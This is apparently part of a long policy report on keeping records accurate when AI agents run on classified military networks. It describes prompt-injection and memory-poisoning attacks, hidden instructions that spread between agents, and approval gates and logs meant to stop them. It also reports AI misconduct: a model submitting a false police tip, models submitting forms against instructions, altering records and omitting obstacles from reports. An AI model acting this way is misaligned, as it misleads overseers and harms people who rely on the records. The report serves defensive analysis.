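Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 filters, prompts and training methods, and found that attackers who adapted to the defence broke most of them. Rules enforced outside the model should be harder to break, because an attacker who fools the model still has to get a forbidden action past a program that doesn't process persuasive text, but the evidence for this is still limited.

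In 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then targeted Progent's weakest part, the language model that updates the rules, by describing the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

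The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and repeated everything three times. In one group no attack succeeded even without Progent, so only the other two are useful for comparison. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand, didn't use software to search for a better one, and didn't try attacks that rely only on permitted actions. Shi and colleagues had reported similar rates for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model. Together the two tests are encouraging, but neither put nearly as much effort into attacks as Nasr and colleagues did.

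In this setting, Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and it required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

### Who assigns the first label

Every system that tracks sources depends on correct initial labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tested the rules cleanly because the labels matched the attacks perfectly, but the owners of a real network have no list of attacks to work from when they label their data.

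The import system is a better place to assign trust labels than SIPRNet itself, because the gearbox bulletin's origin on a public website is still known at import. Officers would also have to mark any outside text they paste into their questions as untrusted. The easiest mistake would be to treat everything already on the network as trusted, which would give the bulletin the same label as a signed maintenance entry.

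Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. LLMbda also treats unlabelled values as trusted, and as public. A classified network should instead treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

One label per record may be too coarse. When a mechanic records a truck's status and adds a remark that the whole company is ready, both arrive in the same signed entry. If that entry has a single trusted label, the remark can influence the agent as freely as the status. Separate labels for each field would let the owners trust the status code and withhold the free-text remark from the planner.

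### Labels that sink and endorsements that nobody checks

Labels become more restrictive as data mixes, so an organisation can end up with nothing it is allowed to use. Biba considered a version of the low-water mark in which a program may write to any data, but the data then drops to the program's level. He rejected it because it reveals bad changes without preventing them. Careless programs would also eventually reduce everything to the lowest level.

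The readiness table could start such a decline. If one row depends on an untrusted bulletin and the whole table becomes untrusted, the supply plan that uses the table becomes untrusted too. An agent that reads the plan the next night would then start its work as untrusted. Labelling each row separately would slow the spread, but only endorsement can reverse it.

If the monitor asks for endorsement too often, people will approve requests without reading them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes making each approval very narrow. Trusted software checks one value from an untrusted document and releases it for one field of one action. A file name from an error log could fill the file-name field, but it couldn't choose the tool or mark the action as approved. This prevents what Santos-Grueiro calls "authority laundering", where evidence gains the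 power to authorise something.

For the gearbox bulletin, a narrow endorsement would cover one number in kilometres, for one production batch, until a set date. The request should show the supply officer the source, the current value and the trucks whose status would change, not just a button marked "approve document". An officer who sees that 30 overdue trucks would be listed as ready might phone the manufacturer.

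Software can check that the number is in the right format and goes to the right field, but it can't check that the supply officer made the call. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got past the gate, but the agent safely completed only 231 tasks. According to the paper, the gate controls what the agent is authorised to do and does not assess the quality of its work.

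### False data within permitted actions

Some attacks need no forbidden action. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop these, such as when an attacker persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices. A supplier could do the same to an agent that recommends replacement gearboxes. The agent would use the right tool and choose from the approved list, but the supplier would have manipulated its choice.

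Agents can also go wrong using only trusted data. In one of the banking tests by Costa and colleagues, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It decided that a payment was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The description might have explained the payment, but the policy allowed the password change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

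Biba's definition of integrity in the MITRE report allows such cases, because a system has integrity if it keeps to a defined code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code. The mechanic who tested truck 41 but recorded the result under truck 14 had the authority to make the entry and signed it properly. The entry would therefore carry a trusted label, and the agent would copy it into a row that it is allowed to write. Biba's rules, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent would all let the agent list truck 14 as fit.

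## What agents write back: memory, official records and messages to other agents

After the readiness agent lists truck 14 as fit, it may save a note about the truck for later nights, a supply planner may copy the entry into a plan, and another agent may read the plan and send its contents on in a message. If the mechanic notices the mix-up with truck 41 and corrects the maintenance record, the note, the plan and the message will still contain the error. A planted instruction can persist in the same way after somebody deletes the document it came from.

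### Memory and delayed attacks

Because the agent's saved notes return to the model's input, a hidden instruction that it reads one night can take effect weeks afterwards.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant reads and stores. Up to 100 harmless sessions follow. When the user mentions one of five sensitive topics, such as tax or health, the stored instruction is meant to make the assistant forward the user's message to the attacker. Software wrote the attack emails by producing eight variants at a time, testing them on a practice version of the assistant and improving the best ones for up to 40 rounds.

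The researchers tested four kinds of memory: the recent conversation history, a searchable archive of past conversations, a list of notes that the assistant edits, and a database of facts that a second model extracts. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini, depending on the kind of memory. The number of harmless sessions made no consistent difference.

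Das and colleagues tested only theft, which an air gap would stop, so their rates may not apply to stored instructions that corrupt records, such as one to list a certain company as ready once an exercise begins. The rates also vary by model. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, ran the benchmark on other models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence. Attacks succeeded up to 75% of the time against Gemma-4-31B, which they ran on their own servers, as would be necessary on an isolated network. A good score on ordinary injection tests is not enough evidence that an agent will resist stored instructions, because *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that leading agents remained vulnerable to delayed attacks even when they resisted attacks within a single interaction.

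An agent may be more likely to follow an instruction after saving it to memory. Many agents put their memories into the system prompt, the part of the input that developers train models to trust most. Defences that mark a tool's output as untrusted no longer apply, because the text now appears as the agent's own memory. If the agent summarised the text before saving it, the original wording may also be gone. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory laundering".

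Das and colleagues tried four defences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the searchable archive, they had these effects:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only what the user types | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after the agent reads outside text | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label stored outside text, and block sending in any session that reads it | 0% | 71% |

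The labelling defence applies the low-water mark to memory, and Das and colleagues proved that it stops this attack. Some tasks fail completely despite the 71% average, because the assistant can no longer read the inbox and then send a reply. Storing only what users type would work even less well for the readiness agent, since nearly everything worth remembering from earlier nights comes from records.

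A proof about a policy doesn't guarantee that the code follows the policy. Jiang and colleagues found that, with each of two kinds of memory, 2 of 20 attacks on the model GLM-5 succeeded against the labelling defence. When the assistant searched its inbox, one part of the program recorded that the session had read untrusted text. The email-sending tool checked a different part, which still listed the session as trusted.

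### PerMIT's confirmation gate

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, lets an agent use untrusted memories if a person approves each one. Like FIDES, it gives the planning model only placeholders for outside text and has a second model, which has no tools, read the text itself. Before the planning model can use an item, software shows a person the exact value, its source and the user's original request. If the person approves, the software makes a trusted copy for use with one named tool and leaves the original untrusted.

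Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers tools that the owners class as sensitive, such as the one that writes the readiness table. The user either typed each value that reaches such a tool or approved that exact value for that tool.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, in which the user types the same things and the model's random choices are the same. The untrusted memory can differ in any way. If D is the complete record of what the software displayed and what the person decided, and B is everything the agent did, then

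D(r<sub>1</sub>) = D(r<sub>2</sub>) ⟹ B(r<sub>1</sub>) = B(r<sub>2</sub>)

Hidden text can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on the screen or a person's decision about it. Full noninterference would allow the text no effect at all.

The proof checker Lean verified the core of both theorems for the single-user case. Both theorems assume that the software labels each item by its true source, never alters a stored item and displays values faithfully. The first also assumes that people mean what they approve. The theorems describe a mathematical model of the software, so they don't cover an attacker who has taken over the program.

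Neither theorem guarantees that the data is correct, because Jiang and colleagues define trust in PerMIT as "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". If a supply officer approves the false interval of 40,000 kilometres, both theorems still hold but the readiness table is wrong.

An approval can also allow more than the person intended, because it is tied to a value and a tool but not to the date, the purpose or the other parts of the request. Suppose an officer approves the word "fit" for the table-writing tool while thinking of truck 14. The agent could then write "fit" for truck 41 without asking again. The owners could prevent this by making the tool accept only a whole row as one value, such as "truck 14, fit, 3 March", because approval of that row would not match any other.

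In the tests, a language model usually took the place of the person at the gate. Jiang and colleagues had each of seven models check its own requests, then tried two small separate models as checkers. No attack succeeded in any of the 21 combinations. However, each combination faced only about 20 attacks, and even with a gate that accepted everything, which they tried on four of the models, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. The results are therefore weak evidence about the checkers' judgement, and nobody searched for attacks designed to fool them. The checkers also wrongly rejected 3% to 34% of harmless requests.

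In one version of PerMIT, an item that ten users have approved for a tool becomes available to everyone without further checks. Suppose each honest reviewer catches a poisoned item 60% of the time and the attacker controls two of the ten accounts. The chance that the other eight reviewers all miss it is 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.07%. If somebody rejects the item, a panel of up to 31 reviewers can still clear it with 20 votes, which adds about 0.8%. The total chance that a poisoned item gets through is at most 0.9% per attempt.

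This risk is greater when reviewers make the same mistakes, and an isolated network makes that likely. Ten supply officers whose only source is the altered gearbox bulletin might all approve the 40,000-kilometre figure.

### Limiting what each memory may be used for

*SAFE-Mem* relies on labels instead of asking a person about each item. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, sort stored claims into five kinds, according to how strongly they bind the agent:

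description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source stated, while a permission changes what the agent may do. Each claim also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish, and a scope, which records whose affairs it covers. The software uses a claim at the lower of the two levels:

level = min(kind, authority)

A web page has only description authority. If a page contains a statement that the agent may skip inspections, the agent treats that permission as a description, so it can report the statement but can't act on it. When the agent writes a new claim to memory, the claim inherits the lowest authority among the inputs that produced it, so a summary can't gain authority that its sources lacked. Only an explicit request from the user to remember something can raise the claim's authority.

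On a benchmark with about 3,000 scored attacks, SAFE-Mem cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with the older GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent also correctly recalled 86.3% of what users had asked it to remember, compared with 75.9% without a defence. A rival system that withheld everything derived from outside text stopped about as many attacks but recalled only 9.6%.

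Repeating a false claim doesn't help an attacker much against SAFE-Mem. When the researchers planted five reworded copies of each attack, SAFE-Mem's attack success rate stayed below 8%. A defence that compares memories for consensus let 68.1% of attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini, because the copies had become the consensus.

SAFE-Mem interrupts people less than PerMIT, but it depends more on a language model's judgement. The model classifies each request by the kind of claim the answer needs. When GPT-5.6-terra did this, its output on whether a description was enough matched human labels for 94% of requests. If the model wrongly classifies a description as enough, the software may admit a claim that it should have withheld. Like PerMIT, SAFE-Mem governs authority but does not address false facts, so a mechanic's mistaken entry about truck 14 would keep the mechanic's full authority.

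### Clark and Wilson's rules for official records

A wrong note in the agent's memory mostly affects that agent, but an error in an official record can affect the many people and programs that rely on it. Businesses faced this problem with their accounts long before computers. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military computer security had concentrated on secrecy, while businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error. They based a model of data integrity on ordinary bookkeeping practice.

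In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change important data only through approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. A bank's transfer program, for example, must subtract from one account exactly what it adds to another. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Separate checking programs confirm that the data is still valid, and every change goes into a log that users can only add to. An approved program must either convert data from outside into a valid entry or reject it.

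The model also requires separation of duty. The employee who orders a part should not also confirm its delivery and pay for it, because fraud then takes at least two people. The person who certifies a program should not be allowed to run it either.

Applied to the readiness table, these rules turn the agent's output into a proposal:

1. The agent writes its rows to a staging table, which commanders and other programs can't read.
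2. An approved program checks that every truck appears exactly once, that fit, unfit and unknown trucks add up to the unit's total, and that each row cites a maintenance record that exists and has the same status.
3. An officer who doesn't maintain the agent reviews the changes and releases the table.
4. The program publishes a new numbered version, keeps the old one and logs who released it.

If somebody finds an error, the program can restore an earlier version within seconds (rollback). Restoring the whole table would also discard every correct change made since that version, so the program should be able to restore single rows.

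The status check in the second step would catch a row where the agent changed "partially mission capable" to "mission capable", if the maintenance database stores the status as a code. It can't catch a misreading of free text or a mistake in the maintenance record itself. A second agent could review the free text, but two agents that run the same model may make the same mistakes, so they don't provide the separation that two employees would.

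### Ten wrong entries a night

Suppose the staging table has 10,000 entries and the agent gets 0.1% of them wrong without any sign of trouble. That leaves about ten wrong entries a night. If review catches 90% of them, about one gets through:

10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 1

Even if the agent is 99.9% accurate and a careful reviewer checks its work, there is a 63% chance each night that the table reaching the commander contains at least one error. About 30 errors would get through in a month.

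A catch rate of 90% would also be hard to achieve. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need nearly 28 hours to read the whole table. Reading a random sample of 500 entries would take under an hour and a half, but the sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of the ten errors. Checking only the entries that changed since the night before is quicker, but it misses trucks whose status should have changed and didn't.

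People are also worse at reviewing when a machine has already given them an answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice, while students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to report.

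Experienced reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rates were 80% and 20%. Reading X-rays is harder than comparing a table with a database, so reviewers of the readiness table may do better. But if they caught only 46% of the ten errors, about five would remain, and at 20% eight would remain.

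The owners can measure their reviewers' catch rate by adding deliberately wrong rows to the staging table and counting how many the reviewers find. The program must remove those rows before it publishes the table. For a small sample of rows, it could also show the reviewer only the maintenance record and ask the reviewer for a status before revealing the agent's answer.

### The false police tip

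An AI model has already sent invented information to a government system. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in and submitted the tip form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the tip included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect.

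The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. The police did not explain why, so it is unclear whether a similar tip would get through. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on October 7. The company said the model appeared to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. But a detective who read the tip could not have known that, because the form recorded nothing about where it came from.

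The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Prohibiting that too might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Staging would prevent both failures, because an agent that can only save drafts can't submit anything by mistake.

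Ghaffary, covering the Anthropic report for Bloomberg in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, adds that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. A government that runs its own copy of a model on a closed network would have to investigate the model's unintended actions itself.

### Obstacles that a report leaves out

An agent can also mislead people by leaving something out of its report, such as the fact that a file was missing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

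If the supply messages for one company fail to load, the readiness agent might fill in that company's row from an older message and report that the table is complete. The row would look like all the others, so an officer reviewing it would have no reason to be suspicious. This error is harder to catch than the false police tip, which contained a sentence that somebody could question.

The owners shouldn't rely on the agent to report such gaps. The program that fetches the records has the expected and actual file counts, so it can add them to the table itself. It can also set a row to "unknown" when a required source is missing, whatever the agent wrote.

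### Classification markings from a machine

Some official records, such as classification decisions, control access to other records. In October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered a pilot to test the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of Air Force AI tools that help decide how information should be classified. Hundreds of officials have the authority to make original classification decisions. The Air Force blamed their outdated software for high error rates and frequent over-classification in a notice cited by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

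People already make many mistakes in this process, and ACME might well make fewer. But even a low error rate produces many errors at this scale. If a system mismarked 0.1% of the backlog, 140,000 pages would be wrong, and 14,000 would still be wrong after a review that caught 90% of the errors. Josh Wallin, who studies defence AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that AI could speed up misclassification as well as reduce it. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use.

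A classification marking that is too high keeps information from allies or units that need it, but an official can lower it later. If the marking is too low and someone releases the document, rolling back the change can't make it secret again. It would therefore make sense to let software raise a marking on its own but require a person to approve any reduction.

If ACME becomes the department's single reference for original classification decisions, its output could become evidence for its own later decisions. If a new marking repeated an old error in that reference, a reviewer who compared the two would find that they agreed. Checking a sample of markings against the judgement of officials who haven't seen ACME's answers would avoid this circularity.

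### Conclusions more sensitive than their sources

A document compiled from correctly marked sources can still have the wrong marking. A truck's maintenance record, a fuel delivery record and a crew list may each reveal almost nothing, but together they can show that a brigade won't be able to move for two weeks. Wallin raised the related risk that an adversary could learn something sensitive by combining separately declassified documents, and that faster declassification would provide more documents to combine.

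The label rules in systems such as FIDES don't solve this problem, because they only ensure that a combined result is at least as restricted as its sources. The correct level may be higher, but the labels don't show when, because that depends on what an adversary could do with the result.

For a fixed product, officials can settle the question in advance. They might decide that a list of up to five trucks keeps the classification level of its records, but a table covering a whole brigade is always Secret. Free-form questions are harder, because a user could ask about five trucks at a time until the answers covered the brigade. The software would have to track what each user has already received, and a person would have to judge unusual questions. A language model could flag those questions, but it would miss some and flag some ordinary ones.

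### How errors pass between agents

Agents on the same network take in each other's output. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists messages, shared memory and shared files as ways for bad content to spread. It also describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals. When the researchers switched off the agents' memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

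Poisoned content can spread between agents that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have separate owners and private memories and can't send each other messages. A poisoned document gets into one assistant's memory, and the assistant later reproduces the hidden content in a document it writes for its owner. The owner shares that document with a colleague, whose assistant reads it. Staff on a classified network routinely exchange documents, so a policy that stops agents from messaging each other would not prevent this spread.

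Permissions can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent that is only allowed to write meeting summaries reads a hidden instruction and copies it into a summary. The readiness agent then treats the summary as background information and acts on it with its wider permissions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) compares this to intruders using one computer to reach a more valuable one, except that the attack is written in ordinary language. The paper notes that the second agent may read the text much later, so a filter that checks each exchange separately could miss the connection. It recommends labels that stay with stored text.

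Accidental errors accumulate along the same routes. If five agents in a row each corrupt 0.1% of the entries they pass on, about 0.5% of entries (50 in 10,000) will be wrong at the end. A check on the readiness table would find only the first agent's errors.

Short, structured messages would limit both problems. The readiness agent could send other agents a truck number, a status code, the maintenance record number and the table version, with no free text. A receiving program could then look up the original record instead of trusting the copy. This would have corrected truck 14's status in the supply plan as soon as the mechanic fixed the record.

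### Logs beyond the agent's reach

Investigators need a history of what an agent did, and the agent should not be able to write or change it. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. An outside attacker or a malicious insider could also direct an agent to delete evidence, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a patching agent that deleted firewall logs.

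The software that carries out the agent's tool requests should therefore write the log. For each request, it should record the model's version, the passages and memories in the input, the values the agent sent, the monitor's decision and the name of anyone who approved it. The log can also include the agent's explanation, but should label it as the agent's, because the explanation may leave out the obstacles that matter most.

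The log needs a separate server with different administrators. A one-way link, like the one that carries files from the low side to the high side, could send entries to that server without letting the agent's servers edit them afterward. An append-only format would reveal later changes by the log's own administrators. The log will contain passages from everything the agent has read, so it must be classified at least as highly as the most sensitive of them.

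Somebody also has to read the log. Anthropic had a transcript of the test but took more than two months to find the police tip. Software can flag simple warning signs, such as an agent using a tool for the first time or an unusual number of trucks changing to "fit" in one night. Using a language model to search the log for subtler problems is riskier, because the log may contain the hidden instructions that misled the first agent. The reviewing model should not have tools or be able to close a case.

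A complete log also makes rollback more useful. If the gearbox bulletin turns out to be false, investigators can list every row that relied on it and every person and agent that read those rows. They can then correct the supply plan and delete the agent's notes. They can't undo decisions people have already carried out, so if a convoy has left with an overdue truck, someone has to contact the driver.

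## Official rules and the decision to accept the remaining risk

No combination of labels, reviewers and logs catches every error, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the readiness agent goes into service. In the US government, an authorising official makes this decision. This is a senior official who takes formal responsibility for operating a system. According to the U.S. Army (2025), nobody else in the organisation can accept the security risk.

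### How a system gets approved

The system's owners first rate how much harm a failure would do, then choose security controls to match. Engineers put the controls in place, and assessors test them. The authorising official reads the evidence and decides whether to grant an authority to operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies this process to AI. If serious flaws remain when the system is due to go live, the official can refuse it, or approve it and record the reasons, the remaining risk and a plan for dealing with the flaws. An official may also accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but must justify this in writing.

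Under the same guide, the servers that run a model need an authority to operate, but the model itself needs only a lighter assessment, and the results go into the servers' file. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation unless the official decides the risk has changed. This makes frequent model updates practical. For the readiness agent, however, a new model could change the table far more than a new server would.

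Authorising officials are also not responsible for how well a model performs, although performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could therefore follow the process correctly and approve an agent that misreads one record in a hundred. The owners of the readiness agent would need to name someone else, perhaps a senior logistics officer, to decide how many wrong rows are acceptable.

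In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new process based on continuous monitoring. It replaces the older Risk Management Framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. Continuous monitoring suits an agent whose documents change every night, but it can only raise alerts about things that software measures, and the false 40,000-kilometre inspection interval would look normal on a dashboard.

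The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, complained in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* that approval can take as long as two years. By then the software and models may be outdated. His department is testing AI agents that would do some of the compliance work, such as writing the long documents that approval requires. That could save months, but an assessor might then judge one agent by what another agent wrote. The testing software should therefore add its results directly to the approval file.

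### Which integrity controls apply

*Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), sets minimum standards for US national security systems. It requires system owners to rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, each as low, moderate or high. Other federal systems use a "high-water mark", where the highest of the three ratings determines all the controls.

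Separate ratings let owners treat integrity as its own problem, but a high confidentiality rating no longer makes up for an integrity rating that is too low. If the readiness agent's owners rated confidentiality high and carelessly rated integrity low, the agent would still get the controls for a high-impact system under the high-water mark. Under the CNSS rules, it could be well protected against leaks but still have weak protection against false records.

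The controls themselves come from a NIST catalogue, which has something to offer on each of the four integrity questions, though not equally:

| Question | Example of a control | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Detection of unauthorised changes | Changes made before the first check |
| Origin | AU-10, non-repudiation | Evidence of who took an action | Stolen or shared keys |
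| Truth | SI-10, information input validation | Checks on format and range | A false value within the range |
| Influence | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Rules on where data may go | How a model reacts to text it may read |

The ratings and the owners' adjustments determine which controls a system must have. For AI, the Department of Defense guide names SI-7 as a way to check models before use and SI-4, system monitoring, as a defence once they are running.

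The CNSS baselines, the starting lists of controls, are based on the assumptions that insider threats exist and that skilled intruders may already be inside the network. Both assumptions are sensible for SIPRNet. But the baselines don't cover the special needs of classified information, so owners have to add an overlay, a further set of controls for a particular kind of system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists a Classified Systems Overlay for this purpose.

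No equivalent for AI agents is ready. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed five AI overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In early December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures. The main change that autumn was the new name, adopted because an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The readiness agent's owners would have to assemble their own list of controls from the general catalogue.

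Rules on classified information and AI still focus on secrecy. In March, ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the US classification system, barred staff from entering classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet or to other unapproved environments. Its notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside information but don't pass users' information back out. ISOO considers this design better for protecting what users type. The readiness agent has much the same design, and the false gearbox bulletin came in through its inward path.

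### The Five Eyes guidance

Cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the owners set it up insecurely, for example by checking its permissions at start-up and never again.
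- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused an error.

Many of the recommended integrity measures are familiar from ordinary security, such as signed commands, attestation and logs that agents can't edit. Others deal with problems specific to agents. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and owners should regularly check running agents against a register of approved ones. Software should check that an agent's task definition is unchanged and compare its current goals with the approved version. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

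Some of the advice is weaker. The agencies want agents to consider how trustworthy their sources are, which language models do unreliably. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other, but two agents built on the same model may share its mistakes. They don't rely on any of these measures alone, and they call filtering an agent's inputs only a partial remedy.

Their most restrictive recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the readiness agent, which reads Secret data and writes a table that commanders rely on.

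The argument for such a strict limit rests on how little anyone can establish about agents beforehand, and it holds even if agents are no worse than people. According to the agencies, small changes in wording can alter the results of security evaluations, and agents may behave differently when they are under test. An owner who can't measure the failure rate can still limit the damage by choosing tasks where failure has minor consequences. The agencies therefore advise starting small, widening an agent's access gradually and prioritizing reversibility over efficiency until testing methods improve.

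### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. He described military AI as a race and ordered monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy it. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that aren't set by law.

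Hegseth argued mainly from competition with adversaries, but there is also a case for speed based on data integrity. Suppose staff compile the readiness table by hand, which takes three days, and 2% of its 10,000 entries change each day. By the time the commander reads it, about

10,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 600

entries are out of date. An agent that produces the table overnight with a 0.1% error rate would add ten errors of its own, and the entries would be less than a day old. Rejecting the agent because it makes mistakes would leave the commander with a much less accurate table.

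Slow approval can also keep an agent on an old model that is easier to manipulate, since the best recent models resist prompt injection far better than those of a year earlier. Some faults appear only in real use, so a small early deployment may reveal more of them than another year of laboratory testing.

These are good arguments, but the comparison of 600 errors with ten leaves out attackers. Delays affect units more or less at random, and a commander who knows that the table is three days old can phone a unit before relying on it. Someone who plants a false document can choose which unit it affects, and the table will still look current. An attacker could therefore make the agent fail when accuracy matters most, even if it makes fewer errors on ordinary days.

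### Whether the two positions conflict

The disagreement is partly within the Pentagon, because one of its agencies, the NSA, co-wrote the cautious guidance. The guidance is general advice to governments, infrastructure operators and industry, whereas the strategy contains orders for the armed forces.

Much of their advice is compatible. An owner can deploy a read-only agent quickly, learn from its mistakes and add permissions later. The Pentagon's rollout of Google's agents has followed a similar order, though not for safety reasons. *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said unclassified networks came first because most users are there, and that classified and top-secret networks would follow.

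The guidance and the strategy conflict over scope. "Non-sensitive tasks" can't include work on Secret data, but the strategy calls for agents that assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. However, secrecy is a poor guide to data integrity risk. An agent that searches Secret manuals for an officer may do less harm than one that automatically orders parts on an unclassified network. The guidance would be more useful to military owners if it addressed secrecy and integrity risk separately.

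They also conflict over testing. Hegseth listed approvals, testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* he called such barriers "operational risks". Unlike removing a duplicate form, removing a test takes away evidence needed to judge whether moving quickly was worth the risk. The strategy's measures of success include deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. An agent that often made unnoticed errors could do well on speed and usage, so owners would need to measure errors too.

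It is unclear whether the Pentagon has enough people to do this. GAO, Congress's watchdog, counted 378 uses of AI that parts of the department had reported by February (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). The office that oversees their responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but those three officials couldn't have told an authorising official how they would detect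 a failure.

Independent testers are also stretched. In February 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That figure covers weapons in general, not only AI.

### Rules in other countries

Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a directive on AI, JSP 936, since 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability, to military projects. The British government also has a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The code and the ETSI requirements both cover AI in general, not agents on classified networks specifically.

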